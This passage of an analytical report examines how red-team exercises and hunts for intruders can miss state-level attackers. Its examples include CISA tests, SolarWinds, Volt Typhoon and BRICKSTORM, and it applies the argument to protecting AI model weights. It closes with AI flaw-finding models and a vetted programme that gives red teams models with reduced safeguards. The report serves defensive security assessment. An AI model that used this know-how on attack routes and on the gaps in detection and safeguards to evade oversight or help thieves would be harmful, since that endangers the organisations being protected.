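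B's quick reaction also does not show that it would usually catch such attacks. By the reasoning used earlier for failed attacks, three catches out of three are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate as low as 37 per cent. That calculation treats the three as independent, but they belonged to one phishing campaign, so the evidence is weaker still. Even if B caught 95 per cent of footholds, an attacker who kept sending emails and gained twenty of them would have about a 64 per cent chance of keeping at least one foothold.

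The second half of the test at B was worth running because it showed that a single missed foothold could have been enough for "full compromise". The trusted agents had let the team back in, so it had not beaten B's defences from the outside. The team then gained access to every employee's email, though it never entered the systems that control the water equipment. eWeek reports that CISA identified no zero-day at either organisation, and that the weaknesses lay in settings, passwords and permissions that the organisations could have checked themselves. If CISA had ended the test when B isolated the third workstation, B would have received an excellent report even though all of those weaknesses remained.

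### Scoring detection against a known intrusion

Comparing the testers' notes with the defenders' records shows how long detection took, or gives a minimum if the defenders never noticed. It also gives a rough share of the testers' activity that the defenders caught. It can also show where detection failed, which the published exercises suggest is the most useful finding.

The federal agency had no record of some of the red team's activity. Equipment failures and short retention periods had left gaps in its logs, which went back only 60 to 90 days, although the team had been inside for five months. The defenders also left one kind of outgoing traffic unmonitored because they believed their parent organisation was monitoring it.

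Other activity left evidence but set off no alarm. A bug in one of the team's programs once sent 8 gigabytes through the network in an afternoon, and the agency's tools didn't classify this as unusual. The agency's software did catch and quarantine several of the team's programs, including the one that arrived with the first phishing email, but nobody looked at the alerts, and reading them wasn't always part of the staff's daily routine.

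System administrators at the agency did notice odd behaviour on the network and spent weeks looking into it, but the security operations centre didn't know about their investigation. The red team could see the administrators searching, so it moved its access elsewhere.

These failures need different fixes. Better detection software wouldn't have helped the analysts who weren't reading their alerts, and telling analysts to read every alert would do little good at Organisation A, where nearly all of them were false. Without a known intrusion to work back from, the agency would have had trouble identifying which problem it had. CISA says that even with a known intrusion, the agency needed to combine its data sources to understand how far the red team had got.

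Once the agency and CISA had used the testers' notes to account for the team's activity, any strange activity that remained might have come from a real intruder. Such unexplained activity is the starting point for the searches for intruders that CISA and others carry out separately.

A detection score has to be read alongside the number of false alarms, because a security operations centre that isolated every machine at the slightest oddity would catch every red team but also stop the business from operating. An exercise measures how often defenders react when an intruder is present, so someone also has to count the alerts that lead nowhere on ordinary days. CISA did examine false alarms at Organisation A, and the thousands of them there explain the missed intrusion better than any fault in the software does.

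Even in a staged attack, the testers can't always tell whether the defenders detected them. In the test published in November 2024, the team took over a set of administrators' workstations, hoping someone would carry them into a more sensitive network. After several weeks it lost contact with them, and nobody asked whether the activity was part of the test. CISA can't say whether the defenders found the intrusion and cleaned the machines, or someone moved them to a place from which the team's software couldn't connect back.

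Of the five organisations, only the water utility's security operations centre caught the team promptly and without a hint from CISA. The five aren't a random sample. Even if they were, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of organisations that would do the same would run from under 1 per cent to about 72 per cent.

### Which exercises become public

Four of the five organisations asked for their test, which could bias the results in either direction. An organisation that invites government hackers in probably takes security more seriously than most and may do better than average. But it may also have asked because its staff were worried. The fifth, a federal agency, did not ask and did badly, though one case can't show how agencies do in general.

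CISA then decides what to publish, and it publishes little. According to a spokesperson quoted in The Record's *CISA red-teamed a 'large critical infrastructure organization' and didn't get caught*, the 2023 advisory was the first on any of its red-team assessments. Starks writes that CISA has rarely published such advisories since then. It may publish even fewer if it has fewer testers. In 2025, CISA denied that it had laid off its red team but said it had ended some contracts. Starks reports that the contractors who left included red-team members.

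Advisories are meant to teach other organisations, and a test in which the defenders caught everything at once would offer fewer lessons than one in which they missed everything for months. The only prompt, unaided detection among the five was published alongside a failure, as a contrast. GRC Report's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose a Divide in How Security Teams Respond* says that CISA developed the 2026 advisory in coordination with the two organisations, and the earlier advisories mention similar arrangements. An embarrassed organisation might presumably object to publication, although anonymity makes that less likely.

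How much this matters depends on how many tests stay private. Suppose, for illustration, that CISA had tested 40 organisations and published only these five, in four of which the defenders had to be told about the intrusion. Going by the published cases alone, the failure rate across all 40 could be anywhere from 10 per cent, if the other 35 all caught the team unaided, to about 98 per cent, if none of them did.

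In *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, CISA says that its teams usually get into the central directory of a network's accounts, and that few defenders can secure and monitor that directory quickly and effectively. This suggests that the published failures are not unusual for CISA's tests. But it is the testers' own general impression, given without numbers, and it concerns organisations that mostly volunteered. Compulsory tests, such as those some financial regulators require, don't rely on volunteers.

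Even though the published tests are a selected group, the 2022 test alone is enough to refute the idea that a large organisation with mature security would surely notice an intruder within three months. An organisation that relies on having seen no intruders would need some reason to think its detection is better, and the federal agency's experience suggests that a good record against an in-house red team isn't reason enough.

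## Can a search for intruders already inside find what was missed?

An organisation that doubts its own detection can search its systems for intruders it missed, using a threat hunt or a compromise assessment. If the analysts find nothing, though, they can't check that result against a known break-in, as they could after a red team had got in.

### How a search proceeds

In both hunts and compromise assessments, analysts generally decide what to look for, collect records, compare them with known signs of an attacker or with normal behaviour, investigate whatever looks odd, and reach a conclusion.

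Nobody can search a large network for everything that might be wrong, so people hunting for intruders have to choose what to look for. Usually they take something that attackers have done elsewhere and work out what traces it would leave. They also need to know what equipment there is to search, because they will miss an intruder on any machine they leave out. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Another BRICKSTORM*, advise organisations hunting for a suspected Chinese espionage group to list their equipment before they search anything. The list should start with devices every organisation has, such as firewalls, and go on to specialised ones that other teams may know about. The last step is to scan the network for devices nobody remembers, such as a machine that somebody should have retired.

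The records are mostly logs of who signed in, which programs ran and which machines connected to each other, along with backups. Analysts can collect only what somebody had already decided to keep. This became a problem for the US Commerce Department in 2023, after intruders got into its email on Microsoft's servers. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private-sector experts, reports in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft switched on more detailed logging for the department. Microsoft couldn't supply the same logs for the preceding weeks, because Commerce hadn't been paying for them and Microsoft hadn't collected them.

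Intruders also destroy records. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American infrastructure, deleted selected log entries to hide its activity, according to CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

Searching for known signs of an attacker, such as internet addresses it has used or programs it has left behind, is quick and raises few false alarms, but it finds only intruders who reuse them. Yoder and colleagues never saw the group they were tracking reuse an address or an identical copy of its program. Scanning for patterns common to different versions of the program worked better.

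Comparing records with normal behaviour can catch an intruder who uses new tools, provided someone knows what is normal. But if the records go back only 90 days and the intruder has been there for a year, for example, there is no clean period to compare with, and the intruder's activity may look normal.

Most of what either comparison turns up has an innocent explanation, so analysts have to follow up each oddity, sometimes by asking an employee what happened. They can also mistakenly dismiss a real attack as a fault or a false alarm.

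A search finds an intruder only if every stage succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts have an 80 per cent chance of success at each of four stages, whatever happened at the earlier ones: looking for the right behaviour, having records of it, spotting it in those records and recognising it as an attack. The search then has a sensitivity of about 41 per cent. If the chance of having the records is only 20 per cent, sensitivity falls to about 10 per cent, and even perfect analysts couldn't raise it above 20 per cent.

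### A hunt that found nobody

In July 2025, CISA (2025) described a hunt it had carried out with US Coast Guard analysts at a critical infrastructure organisation. The organisation had invited them to check whether an attacker had been on its network, and they found no evidence of one.

They also couldn't finish looking for the attacker behaviours listed in their plan. CISA attributes this partly to the organisation's logs. Workstations weren't sending their logs to the central system where analysts could search them. The logs left out details of the commands people had run, and the organisation didn't keep them long enough for a thorough review of past activity. No one had established what normal activity on the network looked like, either.

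Because of these gaps, the hunters couldn't look properly for the intruders who are hardest to find, those who sign in with valid accounts and use tools already on the system. CISA describes Volt Typhoon as working this way. Such intruders rarely trigger alerts, so analysts have to recognise them by their behaviour. The clean result is therefore weaker evidence against these intruders than against ones who trigger alerts.

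One gap, the lack of sign-in records from workstations, coincided with a serious weakness. Many workstations shared the same administrator accounts, and the passwords were stored in readable files. With the organisation's permission, the hunters used one of these passwords to move from one workstation to another. A real intruder could have done the same, but without the sign-in records CISA couldn't check whether anyone had.

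This is why a hunt that finds no evidence may still have missed an intruder. Finding nothing in good records was a reason to think nobody had behaved in the way the hunters were looking for, but where there were no records, they hadn't really searched, and the chance of an intruder was the same as before. Suppose 20 organisations each have an intruder, ten careless and ten careful, and a hunt finds eight of the careless ones and none of the careful ones. The other twelve organisations get a clean report, and ten of them have a careful intruder.

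CISA ranks its findings by risk and puts the logs third, behind the shared passwords and a poorly controlled connection between the office network and the industrial control systems. Although that order makes sense for deciding what to repair, the logs are the most important finding for deciding how much to trust the clean result. The organisation can improve them for the next hunt, but it can't create the missing records of what workstations did in earlier years.

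### How four state intrusions came to light

Some searches do find capable intruders. In the four cases below, investigators suspect or have concluded that the intruders worked for a state.

| Intrusion | Who noticed | How long the intruders had been there | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | FireEye, a victim | Several months | Staff checked an alert that looked routine |
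| US government email, 2023 | The State Department, a victim | About a month, perhaps longer | Extra logs and a home-made alert |
| Volt Typhoon, first traces 2021 | Microsoft, during an investigation at the port of Houston | At least five years at some victims | One investigation led to others |
| BRICKSTORM, 2025 | Mandiant and some of its customers | 393 days on average | Searches of neglected equipment and old backups |

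In the SolarWinds case, the intruders hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a program for managing networks. FireEye, a security company that then owned Mandiant, was among those affected. In late November 2020 it got an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for receiving login codes. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out. FireEye investigated anyway and found that the employee hadn't registered the phone. By then the intruders had been in its network for "several months", according to Mandia's testimony in Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*.

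The State Department also began with alerts that could have had an innocent cause. Its staff had written a rule, called Big Yellow Taxi, that raised an alert when something opened mailboxes in an unusual way. The rule had produced false alarms before, but when it went off in June 2023, the staff rated the alert as moderate, investigated it and contacted Microsoft the same day. The Cyber Safety Review Board says the rule relied on logs that few, if any, of the other victims had bought. Buying them wouldn't have been enough, since few organisations analysed such large logs in detail, and State's rules drew on three years of experience with odd activity in its mailboxes.

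CISA's hunters were already at the State Department on a routine visit when this happened. They switched to helping with the response, but the department's own rule had caught the intruders. The hunters may have been looking for something else, so their search did not necessarily fail. But the case shows that spies can have access to an organisation's email even while skilled hunters are on site.

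Months before FireEye's discovery, the Justice Department had come close to finding the SolarWinds intruders. Schneier (2023), in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*, quotes a WIRED report that the department noticed unusual traffic from a server running a trial version of Orion in late May 2020. The department called in Mandiant and Microsoft, and investigators asked SolarWinds for help, but its engineers couldn't find a flaw in their code. The inquiry seems to have tapered off in July, and in August the department bought the software.

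Schneier writes that the department ignored what it had detected. That seems harsh, given that the department brought in two of the best-qualified companies in the world. More worryingly, the purchase suggests that an inconclusive search had reassured the department about a product that contained malicious code.

FireEye found the code that December. Its subsidiary Mandiant had helped with the earlier Justice Department inquiry that missed it, but may have had a much smaller job there. At FireEye, more than 100 employees worked on the case almost around the clock for weeks. They followed up nearly every other lead on how the intruders had got in, then took the whole Orion platform apart. Such an intensive search is hard to justify unless the organisation already knows that someone has broken in.

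Volexity, another security firm, had dealt with the same intruders for even longer. SecurityWeek reports that they went undetected for several years at an American think tank and came back after the think tank tried to remove them, the third time through Orion. Volexity suspected the server that ran Orion but couldn't work out how the intruders had broken in. Someone had restarted the machines several times before Volexity arrived, and much of the evidence in their memory was gone.

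Once one victim has worked out what to look for, finding the others gets much easier. FireEye published signs of the Orion intrusion the day after it told SolarWinds. In the email case, the intruders used a signing key they had stolen from Microsoft to forge passes to customers' mailboxes. After Microsoft retired the key, it knew any further use must be malicious, which gave it an almost perfect sign to search for. It identified 22 affected organisations and 503 related personal accounts.

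Volt Typhoon also took years to uncover. Microsoft's researchers first saw traces of the group in 2021 while investigating a cyberattack on the port of Houston, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. uncovers hacking campaign targeting Guam's critical infrastructure*. American agencies and their partners publicly described its activity in May 2023. By February 2024, the agencies had confirmed break-ins at several infrastructure organisations. Some of the footholds were at least five years old, so they predated Microsoft's first sighting by about two years.

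The group was hard to spot partly because it did little once it had valid accounts. CISA and its partner agencies believe its aim was to be ready to disrupt services in a future crisis. In some cases it may also have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours. A search for large data transfers wouldn't have found the group, because it wasn't stealing much.

The intruders who used the BRICKSTORM program stayed hidden by settling on network equipment that can't run the usual monitoring software and that security teams often leave off their equipment lists. In several cases they later removed the program, and investigators knew it had been there only because backups still contained it. Some of Mandiant's customers found it by scanning their backups themselves. Old backups are useful records because an intruder may be unable to reach them or may not think to clean them.

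Even after finding an intruder, investigators may never learn how or when the break-in began. Yoder and colleagues often couldn't tell how the BRICKSTORM intruders got in, because the logs they needed had expired. In the email case, Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May 2023, a month before the State Department noticed it. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it may have started earlier, because Microsoft's date depended on logs that the company normally kept for only 30 days.

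Microsoft also failed to find out how the intruders had stolen the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses and assigned teams to investigate them, but nine months later it still had no answer. In September 2023 it had published what it called the most probable explanation, but it later acknowledged that it had found no evidence of the key being where this explanation required. Nobody could say whether the intruders had taken other keys.

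Microsoft learned of this theft only because the thieves used the key on Microsoft's own service, where one customer was watching closely. If a thief copies something and uses it elsewhere, as someone could with a set of model weights, the owner has no such chance to notice the theft.

### What the dwell-time figures count

These cases lasted longer than the 14-day median for breaches that Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median was 11 days the year before, and Mandiant attributes the increase mainly to espionage and North Korean IT workers. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the groups it observed, twice the previous year's share. The share of victims who first learned of the breach from outsiders fell from 43 to 34 per cent.

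Such figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found, so they can mislead anyone using them to track progress. Suppose five intrusions are discovered in a year, after 2, 5, 14, 40 and 122 days. The median is 14 days. If better hunting also uncovers two older intrusions, after 400 days and five years, the median rises to 40 days. The figure looks almost three times worse even though defenders have found more intruders. Finding more old intrusions could explain some of the rise from 11 to 14 days.

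The figures also arrive late. An intrusion that began in 2025 and lasts five years can't appear in them before 2030. Volt Typhoon's oldest footholds were missing from the statistics throughout the years when a warning would have been most useful.

The share of victims who learned of the breach from outsiders varies with the type of attack. In ransomware cases it was only 15 per cent. In the theft of government email, the State Department noticed the intrusion and Microsoft then identified the other 21 organisations, which would put the share at about 95 per cent. Mandia said the dozens of organisations breached through SolarWinds had no idea until law enforcement or a business partner told them. He thought only a few government agencies and a handful of companies could notice such attacks first.

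In a large campaign, one victim may notice the intrusion and warn the others. But an intruder who wants something that only one organisation has may never attack anyone else, leaving no other victim to give a warning. The overall figure of 34 per cent is therefore of little use for judging an organisation with a uniquely valuable secret.

### What a search can correct

When a search uncovers an old intrusion, the organisation has to reconsider its belief that the period was free of breaches, and any decision that relied on that belief. Mandiant's technology chief, Charles Carmakal, expected this to happen to many organisations that used its BRICKSTORM scanner. He told reporters, including CyberScoop's, that some would find intruders still at work and others would find traces of intruders who had left.

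Organisations learn disproportionately from attackers who are easy to catch, and finding old intrusions also partly corrects this bias. An old intrusion shows what a quiet attacker actually did in the organisation's systems, whereas a red team has to guess which of many possible routes such an attacker would choose.

An acquisition is an especially good time to search for intruders. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a mobile network company. Microsoft believes that the group later behind the email theft had already compromised the device of an Affirmed engineer. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer access to its own network, and the intruders got in too. The Cyber Safety Review Board criticised Microsoft for not detecting the compromise before letting the device connect. Searching only the newly acquired equipment would have been a much smaller task than searching Microsoft's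 whole network.

But intruders can react to a search. At one BRICKSTORM victim, they installed a new copy of their program after the investigation had begun and set it to stay silent until a date months away. A compromise assessment that looked only for active communications and ended before that date could have found no sign of them. Repeating assessments, as RAND recommends for developers of advanced AI models, reduces this problem, provided the organisation keeps its records between assessments.

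Analysts can also check whether an intruder would have left a trace. During the email investigation, CISA re-enacted the theft as far as it could without the stolen key and concluded that the intruders couldn't have read the mail without creating entries in the detailed access log. Most of the victims didn't have that log, but for an organisation that had it for the whole period, finding no suspicious entries would have been strong evidence that nobody had read its mail in that way.

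## Why do these methods say least about the most capable states?

RAND's attacker classes are cumulative, so a state at OC5 can do anything a criminal gang at OC3 can do. If a commercial red team reaches a company's most valuable files, a state could have reached them too. If the team fails to reach them, that result applies fully only to attackers no stronger than the team, and RAND found no commercial service that can fully simulate an OC5 operation.

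RAND's 2024 study lists 38 routes that could bring a thief closer to a model's weights. The experts it consulted rated eight as probably feasible for attackers at OC4 or OC5 but not for anyone weaker. A good red team can try many of the other thirty, but a state can usually try the same routes with better tools and more patience, and it can use people and suppliers in ways that testers may not.

### Flaws that only the attacker knows about

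Testers mostly rely on software flaws that are already public. A state can also use zero-days, and it has the most reason to do so against a company that installs updates promptly, because the public flaws no longer work there. So the more promptly a company updates its software, the less an ordinary test resembles a state's attack.

The most detailed figures on how long zero-days stay secret are almost ten years old. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) analysed more than 200 zero-day exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws. The data came from a private research group, called BUSBY in the report, and ran from 2002 to March 2016, when more than half of the flaws were still publicly unknown.

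The group's exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after it found the flaws, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted about a year and a half or less, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart tested whether features such as the type of flaw or the kind of software predicted how long an exploit lasted. They found nothing statistically significant, though their sample may have been too small to reveal a pattern. On that evidence, defenders couldn't have improved their chances by concentrating on one kind of flaw.

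Outsiders also rarely found and disclosed the same flaw soon afterwards. They disclosed 0.9 per cent of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical 90-day period, about 5.7 per cent in a typical year, and about 40 per cent over the whole 14 years. In the time a three-month red-team exercise takes, all the world's public researchers together therefore typically disclosed less than 1 per cent of this group's flaws. A red team can concentrate on the software that one company uses, but it has only a handful of people.

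Ablon and Bogart suggest that a state may need only a few such flaws in reserve for each product. If it holds three for the same system, and each has an independent 5.7 per cent chance of becoming public within a year, the chance of losing all three in that year is about 1 in 5,400. Assuming independence probably understates the chance, because when someone discloses one flaw, other researchers examine the same code and often find more.

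Testers could in principle buy zero-days. But those that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, so a bought collection may not represent what a state's own researchers have found very well.

The study compares one private stock of flaws with public discoveries, so it doesn't measure how much two states' stocks overlap. That overlap could be higher than the one the study measured, because the states may search in similar ways, or lower, because neither needs many flaws in the same product. The comparison with public discoveries is more useful to a company trying to protect itself, since a second state that found a flaw would have little reason to report it.

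A larger study, *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), used more than 2,600 flaws and concluded that independent discovery was more common than the 1 to 9 per cent that earlier work had reported. Both studies predate AI systems that can find serious flaws in large numbers, so their figures are best treated as historical rather than current.

States also use methods other than zero-days. Ablon and Bogart note that targeted phishing usually doesn't need them, and CISA's red team took full control of two organisations without identifying any zero-days. A test without zero-days can therefore find many of the weaknesses that a state would probably try first. If it finds none, the company still doesn't know what would happen if the state tried something else.

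### Weeks against years

A red team of four working for 30 days, roughly the scale that Happe and Cito's testers described, does 120 person-days of work. RAND's OC4 class allows for a hundred people working for a year. At 250 working days each, that is 25,000 person-days, about 200 times as much. A thousand people working for two years, which is within OC5, would do more than 4,000 times as much work as the red team.

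Giving a red team a larger budget would narrow this gap by less than the figures suggest. RAND warns that a common measure of an attack's difficulty, the cost of developing it from nothing, is misleading for states, because they reuse their tools and infrastructure and each additional operation costs them relatively little. The US Defense Department alone budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. A red team with $10 million for a single exercise would have to build or buy much of what a state spending the same amount on an operation already owns.

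A state can also wait for its target to make a mistake. Suppose a configuration error leaves a system open for one week a year. A four-week test at a random time has about a 10 per cent chance of overlapping with that week, while an attacker who watches all year is certain to overlap with it. If the test misses that week, fixing everything the testers found wouldn't help much, because the opening didn't exist when they looked.

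States can't give every target this much attention. RAND says even the most advanced ones rarely carry out OC5 operations, although leading states can run more than a hundred standard operations a year. A company with ordinary trade secrets may never face an OC5 attack, but one that holds something a government badly wants can't count on being overlooked. A short test is least informative for that second kind of company.

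### Routes that testers may not take

RAND's list of attack methods includes bribing or extorting employees, getting an agent hired, and attacking through suppliers of equipment, software or services. A company can authorise testers to attack its own computers, but it can't authorise them to threaten an employee, and it can't consent to an attack on a supplier's behalf. Contracts further limit what testers can attack, as CISA noted about connections to partner organisations.

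Companies can test these routes only in part. Phishing exercises show how many employees fall for a trick, and RAND's benchmark for SL3 calls for tests of physical security and of insider threats. A tester playing a disloyal employee can show what such a person could reach, but not how many employees would accept a bribe or what they would do if somebody threatened their families. A company could have testers offer its staff fake bribes, but an employee who turns down a stranger's money might still give in to blackmail, and staff who learned of the trick might trust their employer less.

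When a route of attack can't be tested, sensitivity is zero, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged. Experts' priors for these routes vary widely. Those RAND consulted mostly agreed about how feasible ordinary digital attacks are, but gave very different answers about attacks that rely on people, suppliers or physical access. They also agreed less about OC4 and OC5 attackers than about weaker ones. The one point of growing consensus was that insiders are a serious risk, so the untested part of the problem is probably large.

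### Attacks that nobody has published

An adversary emulation can copy only attacks that somebody has caught and described, so it leaves out the many state attacks that RAND's specialists knew about but that aren't public. RAND lists a few advanced attack routes because several experts testified that states had used them, although no public evidence was available. A red team working from published reports would know that such an attack existed but not how to imitate it. Some methods may be unknown even to the specialists. RAND cites cases in which states developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them.

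An emulation of a particular state group therefore tests a company only against what the group did in operations that someone noticed. These were probably not its most careful operations, and the group can read the published reports too. Copying old behaviour is still worthwhile, because attackers tend to keep using methods that work. But preparing for the emulation may improve a company's ability to detect old attacks without helping it detect new ones.

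Searches for intruders have the same weakness when analysts look for known signs, and a capable intruder can also avoid leaving records or erase them. Hiring a second firm helps less than it seems to. Suppose half of a state's intruders use public methods, and each of two firms would independently find 60 per cent of those intruders but none of the rest. Together the firms would find 42 per cent of all the intruders. The total would never exceed 50 per cent, however many firms the company hired.

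When a zero-day becomes public, defenders can sometimes look back through their logs for signs that someone used it against them. But three-quarters of the flaws in Ablon and Bogart's study stayed secret for more than a year and a half, far longer than companies usually keep their logs. If a state used such a flaw soon after finding it, most victims would no longer have the relevant records by the time it became public.

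### What assumed breach recovers

The main reply to these objections is assumed breach, in which testers start with the access a state might gain, so they don't have to imitate how it gets in. Ablon and Bogart apply a similar idea to defence in general, advising organisations to start from "the assumption of compromise" and design their systems to contain the damage. RAND says that anyone aiming for SL3 has to assume that attackers have unexpected access, perhaps because they are insiders, have zero-days or have studied the system for longer than its developers. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", meaning that such an attacker will eventually find a flaw in any part of a system it can attack.

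The argument for assumed breach is clearest as a product of two probabilities:

P(theft by this route) = P(first step succeeds) × P(the rest succeeds, given the first step)

A state's secret advantages make the first factor hard to estimate, but it can't be more than 1, so the product can't exceed the second factor. If the later defences would stop 90 per cent of state intruders who had a certain kind of access, a state could succeed by that route at most 10 per cent of the time, even if it always gained the access. A company could know this limit without knowing which zero-days the state could use to get in.

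A bad result leaves much more uncertainty than a good one. If testers always reach the target from the access they were given, the chance of theft equals the chance that an attacker gains that access, which the exercise didn't test. The company has good reason to repair the later defences, but it still doesn't know whether a theft was likely.

The ceiling is also only as accurate as the estimate of the second factor. A state that used one zero-day to get in can use another on the next barrier, so stopping the testers there doesn't show that a state would be stopped. The trusted agents can address this by letting the testers past each barrier in turn, much as trusted agents let CISA's team back into the water utility after the defenders had caught it. The company then learns what each barrier protects and whether anyone notices the testers beyond it. But if the agents waive every barrier,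 the exercise no longer measures how hard any of them is to overcome.

Assumed-breach tests are probably most informative about detection. However thieves get in, they still have to find the target and copy it. Copying model weights can mean moving terabytes of data, and a tester needs no zero-days to check whether that sets off an alarm. The result counts only if the defenders pass without help, and it doesn't apply to a state that can hide the copying better than the testers did.

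The method works better for some of a state's advantages than for others:

| What testers lack | What the company could give them | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | A foothold on a machine, as if a flaw had let them in | Which products a state has flaws for |
| Years of preparation | Designs, source code and a map of the network | Which future mistakes a patient attacker would exploit |
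| Bribed, coerced or planted staff | An ordinary employee's access | How likely anyone is to cooperate |
| Influence over suppliers | Control of one supplier's product | Which suppliers a state could reach |
| Unpublished methods | Nothing specific | What the methods are |

The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix, because someone has to think of a route before the testers can start from it. A company can't give testers access to a device it has forgotten it owns, and the BRICKSTORM intruders favoured this kind of neglected equipment. A large company may also have hundreds of suppliers, and each starting point it wants to examine adds to the testers' work.

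Even when assumed breach greatly improves a test, a clean result may not change the overall estimate much. Suppose again that there is an 80 per cent chance that a company's defences are inadequate against a top state. An ordinary red-team exercise might expose inadequate defences 20 per cent of the time, and an assumed breach might raise that to 50 per cent. If adequate defences always passed, a clean result would lower the chance that the defences are inadequate to 76 per cent after the ordinary exercise and 67 per cent after the assumed breach. But if the head start also let testers beat 30 per cent of adequate defences, the second figure would be 74 per cent. The stronger argument for assumed breach is that it finds weaknesses that matter however the attacker gets in.

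### Do AI systems that find flaws narrow the gap?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to about 50 partners instead, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and its partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Anthropic expected many other companies to develop equally capable models soon, and said that nobody, itself included, had strong enough safeguards against their misuse.

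Analysts disagree about how much of this was new. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, estimates that Mythos is about seven months ahead of the previous trend in writing programs that exploit flaws, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The advance in finding flaws is less clear, because earlier models were already good at it and Glasswing brought a surge in spending, including up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic hasn't released the details.

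For testing, how much work any model can save matters more than which model is best. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 flaws using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, when it usually finds five to ten a month. The company also said that such models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks that would take human professionals days. AISI's evaluation gave the model network access at the start, as an assumed-breach test does.

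This helps most with the shortage of time. At Palo Alto's rate, a company could do forty years' worth of penetration testing in a little over two years. A company that tested continuously would have a good chance of catching a hole that opens for one week a year. But forty runs of the same model share the same blind spots, so they can't replace the forty or more independent clean tests that the earlier example required against a top state.

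Whether AI also reduces a state's advantage in zero-days depends on whether defenders now find the same flaws that the state has found. Newer figures on duplicate discovery don't settle this. A developer of Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, estimated in May 2026 that people were reporting perhaps a third of its valid security flaws more than once (Bagnall, 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to a security mailing list). By contrast, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 4.4 per cent of Anthropic's 37,966 reported findings as duplicates. The first figure comes from one program and the second from many, and Anthropic had made fewer than a fifth of its findings public, so more duplicates may emerge.

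Neither figure includes the flaws that states have kept secret. If a third of those became public each year, a state with three independent flaws in the same system would have about a 4 per cent chance of losing all three within a year. That is far higher than 1 in 5,400, but the state would still usually have a way in, and it could use AI to look for replacements.

Some evidence suggests that the models can find the flaws a state's experts have found. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, although the model didn't find entirely new kinds of flaws. But Ablon and Bogart thought that private and public researchers might find so few of the same flaws because they searched in different ways. A state that knows which flaws the popular models find can concentrate on the ones they miss.

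A clean result from such a model can still be meaningful, because the model has a record of finding flaws elsewhere, as the compiler-testing tool described earlier does. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, it reported five problems. One was a real flaw of low severity, and the other four reports were mistaken. This is fairly good evidence that curl contains few flaws that AI tools can find, but much weaker evidence that no state knows of a flaw in it.

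Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. By 22 May, open-source developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported to them, and some had asked it to slow down. That count was early, since developers conventionally get 90 days before details become public. But in November, VulnCheck still counted only 217 findings marked as fixed. Just 15 of those fixes dated from after September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in the same period. These numbers may overstate the problem. Anthropic says that developers fix some flaws without announcing it, and companies can repair their own code faster. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but we can't tell from that total how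 many the partners have fixed.

Attackers can use the same tools. Bagnall points out that AI makes it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into a working attack, which puts anyone who updates slowly at greater risk. So far, confirmed attacks don't suggest that AI-found flaws are especially dangerous. VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws from the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, describes this as roughly the rate for all flaws.

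The share of exploited flaws that attackers were already using by the day of publication also fell, from 29 per cent in 2025 to 23 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind these figures, thinks defenders currently have the advantage. He may be right about attackers in general, but the figures include only exploitation that somebody noticed, so they are little help in judging a state that uses a flaw quietly against one or two targets.

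Approved testers have better access to some models than ordinary criminals do. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded a programme that gives vetted security teams versions of its models with fewer safeguards. With the tier meant for red teams, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 34 of 50 simulated attack tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. For users outside the programme, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. But a state with its own model doesn't need approval. An AI company may have a further advantage in protecting its own weights, because it can test its defences with a new model before outsiders can use that model to attack them.

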